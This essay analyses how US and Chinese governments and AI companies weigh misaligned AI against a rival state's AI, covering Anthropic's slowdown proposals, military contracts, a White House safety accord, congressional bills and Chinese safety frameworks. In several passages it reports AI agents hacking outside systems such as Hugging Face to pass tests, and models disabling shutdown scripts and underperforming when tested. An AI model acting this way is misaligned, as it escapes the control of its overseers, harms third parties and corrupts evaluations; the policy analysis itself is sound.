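Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, makes this case against Chinese developers. It cites a US government test of R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The paper also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. These figures are good evidence of weak safeguards, but a closed model with weak safeguards would comply too. Open weights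 make the problem worse because nobody can fix it after release.

Supporters of open weights reply that outside researchers need the weights to look inside a model or retrain it in experiments. The experiments on secret loyalties, for example, used open-weight models. Open weights also stop a few companies, or the governments that regulate them, from deciding who may use AI.

Chinese developers have tended to give commercial and cultural reasons for publishing their models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a company from competitors only for a while, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. A company with few chips also gains from publishing its models, since customers can run them on their own machines.

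Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the rival-state threat to argue for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He thought that closing American models would deny them to universities, small companies and friendly countries but not to China, because spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive. The argument weakens as companies get better at protecting their weights. It also applies less to the newest models, where even a few months' delay might matter. In July 2025, however, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

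For someone who fears a rival state, whether a developer should publish its best model depends on who is ahead. A leader that publishes gives away its advantage, while a follower gives away much less and may win over the leader's customers. Anthropic's paper reports that Chinese labs seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, as one would expect if they were nearing the frontier. However, Moonshot still published Kimi K3 in July.

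For someone who fears loss of control, a model's abilities matter much more than its nationality. A small model is useful to researchers and adds little danger, but an agent that can run a long hacking campaign is much more dangerous. A developer could keep its newest model closed and publish it only after many months of use without a serious incident.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic is the fullest example of a company that acts on both fears. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States slowed itself down, China would jump ahead. He proposed using chip export controls to build a lead, then spending part of it on safety. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the country might be able to spend six months making sure its systems were safe. Aschenbrenner had used the same figures in 2024.

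In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. He wrote that if every company in the democratic world slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He also named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

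Anthropic's *2028* followed in May. It describes two futures:

- In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Democracies set the rules for AI, and China has more reason to cooperate.
- In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them more widely in its economy, its armed forces and its hacking operations. Cheap Chinese AI spreads through much of the world, and authoritarian governments help to set the rules.

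The paper also treats a close race as a safety problem. If Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to skip precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. But the paper recommends tightening chip controls, protecting American models from copying and exporting American AI, and does not recommend that American companies slow down.

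The claim that a large lead would make China more cooperative is doubtful. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's writing. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet treats it as an obedient tool when he discusses what China would do with it. But both views could be true of different generations of AI systems.

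In September Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but now he thought they could use the time well.

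He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, says Anthropic's promise is the first time a lab has committed to act alone, but considers the three steps modest.

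The fear of China remained, and according to the passage Bauschard quotes, American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. Amodei argued that if Chinese projects took the lead, they would run the misalignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. In January he had thought China's refusal to slow down made an American slowdown pointless, but by September he thought it only limited how long the slowdown could last.

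That limit is tight. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, but in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead, like the one in *2028*, or from China agreeing to slow down too.

Pursuing the longer lead makes the agreement harder to reach. In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry replied that the essay showed Washington was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

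### The six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. No incident had prompted the decision; Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. The delay therefore helped guard against both threats, but it gave up some of the company's lead.

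Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also roughly an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China. But Lifland, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later training run with better methods.

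Two other measures do more in the same model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait. Both estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Each is the middle value of a very wide range, so the estimates are more useful for comparing the measures than as exact figures.

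An estimate of lost time also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of work prevented the theft of a model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on schedule. Outsiders cannot easily check how Anthropic uses the time. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The evaluators inside the company could also check.

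Lifland's larger objection is that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, much longer than any American lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but go as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei and Lifland both accept that a rival can force the United States to move faster than it would like, but they disagree about how much time safety requires and when to start negotiating.

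### What employees and Microsoft have proposed

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Amodei's September essay made a similar call and took up the phrase. The letter's request is easier to reconcile with fear of a rival than an immediate halt would be, because a government can develop the tools for a slowdown before deciding whether to use them.

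Microsoft has concentrated on how models behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September, puts human control above capability and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than break the rules to complete it. OpenAI's agents did the opposite when they attacked Hugging Face to pass an impossible test. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and writing a rule does not ensure that a trained model will follow it. Even if Microsoft's models followed the code, it would not protect against a foreign government that trained its own models to obey different rules.

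### The dispute over military use

Anthropic's military contracts required it to decide which uses of its AI the threat from rival states could justify. The company had supplied Claude to the US defence department, and Amodei believed that democracies needed AI to defend themselves. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

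At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order.

Amodei had different reasons for the two exceptions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, which is close to the worry about misaligned systems. He objected to mass surveillance because of what an obedient system could do for the American government. Neither exception came from a general refusal to build weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies. He would ban their use at home and have courts and senior officers oversee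 them, possibly through an off switch.

The department also had a reasonable argument. Elected governments, rather than companies, normally decide how armed forces may use lawful weapons, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier that may object during a war. But a company knows its models' weaknesses better than its customers do, and the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI can infer about people from data that the government is free to buy. Amodei's proposal to close that loophole would settle the question by law rather than by contract.

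### Do these fears serve the companies' interests?

Critics in China think Anthropic's fear of their country helps its business. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute added that once people believe AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. Such a company can expect protection from foreign competitors and more patience from regulators at home.

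American critics make a related point. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a country's authoritarianism is an internal characteristic and does not show that the country threatens others. Anthropic answers this in part by pointing to Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies, and to exports of surveillance technology that other autocrats use against dissidents. This is evidence that China's government would use AI beyond its borders, but much weaker evidence that China would try to dominate the world.

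The commercial motive is real, but there are commercial interests on the other side too. American chipmakers lose sales to export controls and have lobbied against them. Anthropic has also given up potential business out of fear of China, by asking the US government to restrict a market of more than a billion people.

The charge that fear of rogue AI is also good business comes mostly from the United States. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous. He added that trading some performance for reliability made commercial sense, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Rules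 that keep companies in their current positions may benefit the leader, and a rich company can afford tests that a new competitor cannot.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company does this sometimes but not always. The details of Amodei's proposals are better evidence of his motives. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points.

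Sacks's question about why Anthropic does not simply slow down alone is harder to dismiss. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post answers that if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when a careful company leads and only 60 percent when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But every company can believe it is the careful one. Three companies that each reason this way will all keep racing, even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

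A company may be right about a claim it has an interest in, but that interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. Some of that evidence already exists for misaligned AI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, and UK AISI reported on a failure in its own tests. Outsiders can check less when Anthropic attributes an attack to the Chinese state without publishing the evidence, or estimates how large a lead chip controls could secure.

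## How does the US government rank the two threats?

The US government ranks the threat from a rival state's AI first. Most of its binding measures, such as chip export controls and orders to the armed forces, are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. It began to address misaligned AI directly only in September 2026, and has so far relied on voluntary promises from companies. Congress has stronger proposals before it but has passed none.

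### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024 it made 32 recommendations, the first of which was to set up an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. According to MeriTalk, the commission meant systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies.

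The recommendation covered funding, contracts and priority for supplies, but not how to control a system that could outthink its builders, so it addressed only the threat from a rival state. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Kuiken's argument would still have some merit if China were not racing, because a country might gain from being first, but there would be much less reason to hurry.

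### The AI Action Plan

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, released that July, describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military.

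The plan also recommended research on how to understand and control AI models, which people worried about misaligned AI want too. Its stated reason was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. An official who supports the research for that reason would fund enough to make weapons dependable, which may be much less than controlling a superintelligence would take.

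### Selling chips to China

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the restrictions partly to a belief that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate the rest for good. Someone who believes this would value every month of Chinese delay. The restrictions might also help against misaligned AI, because they limit how many developers can train frontier models and give American companies time they could spend on safety.

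Several of Trump's advisers understood the AI race differently. Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Chinese companies to have a reason to develop their own.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was far better than anything Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China just before the announcement. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

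Whether these sales make sense depends mostly on when AI becomes decisive. If that is 20 years away, chips sold now will be obsolete by then, and the revenue will have helped Nvidia design better ones. But if AI systems take over most AI research within a few years, the same chips will help Chinese developers just when a short lead matters most. Krishnan's remark predates the rapid advances of 2026, which make the second possibility harder to dismiss.

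Chips also reach China illegally. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

### Speed before alignment in the armed forces

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January. In one sentence of the memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

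Hegseth did not define "alignment." The passage is about working faster, so he could conceivably have meant agreement between offices. The Decoder takes it to mean the alignment of AI systems, which is the more natural reading in an AI strategy. It also reports that the Navy has since adopted the same trade-off.

The orders that go with this sentence require the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a main criterion when it buys AI. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth's list of barriers includes testing and certification. One of the strategy's seven leading projects develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

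Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the side that learns fastest will win. Delay is risky, since soldiers with a year-old model might face an enemy with a new one. But he gave no estimate of either risk, and 30 days is not long to find a model's flaws. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. The strike on the school in Minab, seven weeks after the memo, also suggests that speed can be dangerous.

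A critic in Inkstick complained that the strategy measures success by how quickly the military adopts AI instead of by how reliable the AI is. This is mostly fair, though Hegseth asked for figures on the systems' effect on missions as well as on how fast they are deployed and how much people use them. GenAI.mil, the department's main platform for generative AI, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Many of them use it for office work, where a faulty model can do less harm than in a weapon.

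Hegseth also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This demand led to the department's break with Anthropic in February.

### Early access to new models

Officials became more worried about American companies' models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examine early versions of their models.

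Trump's executive order of 2 June went further by calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with companies to find and repair software flaws, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster.

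Ten days later the government stopped relying on consent when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

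Export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, so legally the withdrawal belongs with the rival-state threat. What the officials were looking for is less clear, because the government has kept its framework secret. If they were also looking for misalignment, their review did not prevent Anthropic's Mythos 5 from attacking real people and organisations later in July, during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test.

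In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). As of early November, the administration was still refusing. Secrecy may stop a hostile government from learning which AI abilities American officials fear most, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests would catch a model that deceives its developers.

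### The White House accord

The first major federal response to misaligned AI came after the summer's incidents. On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways.
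2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this.

The first layer also covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so the accord addresses misuse too. But the words about unintended hacking closely fit the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The controls apply during training, so they would cover even a model its developer never plans to release.

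The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Under the text, the measures could still become law later.

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The companies will therefore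 choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards the auditors are meant to check. Companies that miss a deadline will face embarrassment but won't be fined.

### Trump's change of tone

Trump's statements moved in the same direction as the accord, but not steadily. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he presided over an agreement about models that hack without permission, and promised not to "stifle" the technology.

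In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a remark from 4 December that AI "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

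He once denied the danger and now admits some of it, which makes it easier for officials and Republicans in Congress to work on the problem. His condition for accepting precautions has hardly changed. They must not shrink the United States' lead by much, which rules out any precaution that works only by slowing development.

### What Congress might let the government block

In 2026 the White House proposed a national policy framework that would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws with federal rules, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, after the summer's incidents, ARI (2026) and other advocacy organisations cited models that had escaped oversight and called for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. Senators were already negotiating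 a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

By early December there were three serious proposals. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

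| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model it had not approved | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | The release of unacceptably dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a set rate | Government evaluators inside the companies |

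Rules on releasing models guard mainly against misuse by outsiders, and would not have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act would address that case better because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Its sponsors also want to make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

The limit on growth is the clearest response to loss of control in any of the proposals. CAISI could cap how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them, and could require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A government that feared only foreign misuse of American models would have little reason to want such a ban.

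The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Amodei is right, much more dangerous groups of agents could exist within a year. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

### How the race came to dominate policy

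Serious American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's government announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to ask for contracts, export controls or lighter regulation, according to research by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim that the Transformer article summarises.

In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the military, pressed for more defence spending on AI. The defence department's request for AI funding rose from about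 $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

Opponents of regulation used the argument too. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the federal government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

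People who feared misaligned AI also helped to spread the idea of a race. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended five times as much military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, one of the people WIRED linked to the controls that followed, had worked for the commission and studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research centres that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) Someone who expects AGI soon may fear both losing control of it and losing the race to it, but Washington found it easier to act on the fear of losing the race.

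This history is good evidence that companies used the fear of China when it suited them, but weaker evidence that they created the policy, because they wanted different things. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls while Nvidia fought them, and each said its plan would beat China. Biden's controls also cost American chipmakers sales, which is hard to explain if officials were simply doing what industry wanted.

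Officials also had reasons to worry about China that didn't depend on lobbyists, including its hacking of American organisations and its claim to Taiwan. A government cannot wait for proof that a rival has decided to race. Sacks argued that Biden's order on AI had restrained American companies without anyone asking whether China would restrain its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. His argument assumes that American standards would be safe, which was difficult to claim in a year when most known incidents involved American models.

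Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Regardless of how far China is racing, American rhetoric affects debate there. One Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the first line of the AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### Measures that work against each other

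American policy mixes the two threat models without saying how much of one kind of safety it would trade for the other. Some measures help against both threats, but several help against one at the expense of the other:

| Measure | Effect on the danger from misaligned AI | Effect on the danger from a rival state's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Leaves fewer flaws for a stray agent to exploit | Leaves fewer flaws for foreign hackers to exploit |
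| New models for the military within 30 days | Leaves little time to find faults | Keeps American forces up to date |
| H200 sales | Help more developers to train powerful models | Shrink the American lead in computing power, but may keep China dependent on American chips |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Give safety researchers more time | Shorten the American lead unless China slows down too |

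Exports of American AI create a further conflict. At a summit in India in February 2026, US officials promoted these exports to friendly governments and rejected global governance of AI in favour of each country's "AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Exports may keep those countries from relying on Chinese systems. But if a dangerous flaw were found in a widely exported model, many governments would have to act at once, and the United States has opposed the kind of institution that could coordinate them.

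US policy is inconsistent even about the rival-state threat. Hegseth's memo treats a delay of months in adopting a model as a serious military danger, while the H200 sales may give Chinese developers the computing power to catch up by months. Sacks could reply that whose technology the world uses matters most, and that the armed forces can still quickly adopt the best of it. That reply works only as long as AI gives no country a decisive advantage, and the possibility of such an advantage led the commission to propose a Manhattan Project.

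## How does the Chinese government rank the two threats?

In practice, the Chinese government seems to rank a rival state's AI above misaligned AI. An official Chinese document warned about loss of control in September 2024, two years before the White House accord, and the warnings have become more specific every year. But China's security officials write mostly about American AI and other hostile uses of the technology. The government also fears that AI will weaken the Communist Party's hold on information and public order, and most of its binding rules on AI address that threat.

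### Loss of control in Chinese documents

The warnings come mainly from TC260, a technical committee that *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and has published a safety framework every September since 2024.

In the first version, TC260 would not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. In the second version, in 2025, TC260 added that AI's intelligence might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large jump, The Straits Times reported. Such a jump would leave regulators little time to react to early signs. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun of the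 Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the principle a "major leap" in how China governs AI, in a commentary on the CAC's website that China Daily quoted.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats much of the danger as already present. In the preface, TC260 describes AI as "self-accelerating" because models have begun to improve themselves, and asks whether people will still be able to foresee and control where this leads. The framework describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 names no companies, but the last case closely matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The framework also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to launch a cyberattack.

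The same document also treats rival states as a threat. It lists export controls by "certain countries" as a security risk because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software, and it warns that uneven progress in AI is upsetting the balance of power in cyberspace. It calls innovation the first priority, though it gives development and safety equal weight in principle.

The CAC and other agencies turned some of these ideas into guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents, and to recover from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, but list it beside poisoned data and software flaws, which suggests that the regulators had ordinary malfunctions in mind as well as an AI escaping human control.

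In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" and that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He repeated the point about human control in Washington in September.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) asks whose control Xi means when he talks about keeping AI under human control. A leader might want this because AI could escape, or because it could weaken his party. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it harder to tell which concern Xi has in mind. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants the United States to win the technology competition, but the ambiguity exists regardless of Lee's affiliation.

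The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, has ranked the risks more openly. It gave loss of control "medium-low priority", according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. CAICT thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. This was before the incidents of summer 2026, which are a good reason to raise the estimate of likelihood. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT had already added deception and loss of control to its safety tests in February.

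### The fear of American AI

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six dangers from AI in an article on 13 September. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives them in this order:

| Danger | What Chen has in mind |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces spread faked videos and AI-written rumours |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit software flaws |
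| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products |
| Technological imbalance | Some countries use their lead and export controls to hold others back |
| Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible |
| Warfare | Whoever has better algorithms gains the initiative, as in the war with Iran |

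Five of the six dangers involve foreign governments or other hostile actors. The fifth one listed, danger to social order, comes closest to misaligned AI, but it concerns biased or unaccountable systems more than systems with goals of their own. AI agents appear under spying, as tools an outsider could take over remotely.

Chen's ministry catches spies and protects the Party, so one would expect him to look for enemies. His article is better evidence of what the security services fear than of what the whole government does. Still, he is one of the most powerful officials to have written about AI risk in such detail. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not for slower development.

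Chinese companies have drawn a similar lesson from Mythos, which Anthropic first gave mostly to American organisations. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wants China to have its own equivalent. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. He also told Ma (2026), in *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”*, that without a new response China would face a second period of "one-way transparency", in which others could see into its systems but it could not see into theirs.

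Zhou sells security software, so the alarm is good for his business. But other companies also took the threat seriously. In June, Chinese makers of chips, operating systems, databases and security software agreed to work together to protect critical infrastructure, in a scheme resembling Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

This fear also shaped China's reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, called it a Cold War tactic, and a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed it as "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a matter of sovereignty (The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026)).

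The Cold War reading has some basis, since Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls on China. But Beijing can reject an American plan without denying the danger. On 14 September, the foreign ministry issued its rebuke and TC260 released its third framework. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, thinks Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set the standards.

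### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that the story of a race to superintelligence comes mostly from Americans. American companies, officials and commentators have said that China is trying to build superintelligence first and dominate the world, but Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little public evidence of a state programme with that aim. China's plans have mostly concerned using AI throughout the economy.

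Chinese policy since then largely fits this account. The government's "AI+" initiative aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach usage rates of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A country can meet such targets with models well short of superintelligence. The targets reward officials for getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, whether or not the models are the best in the world.

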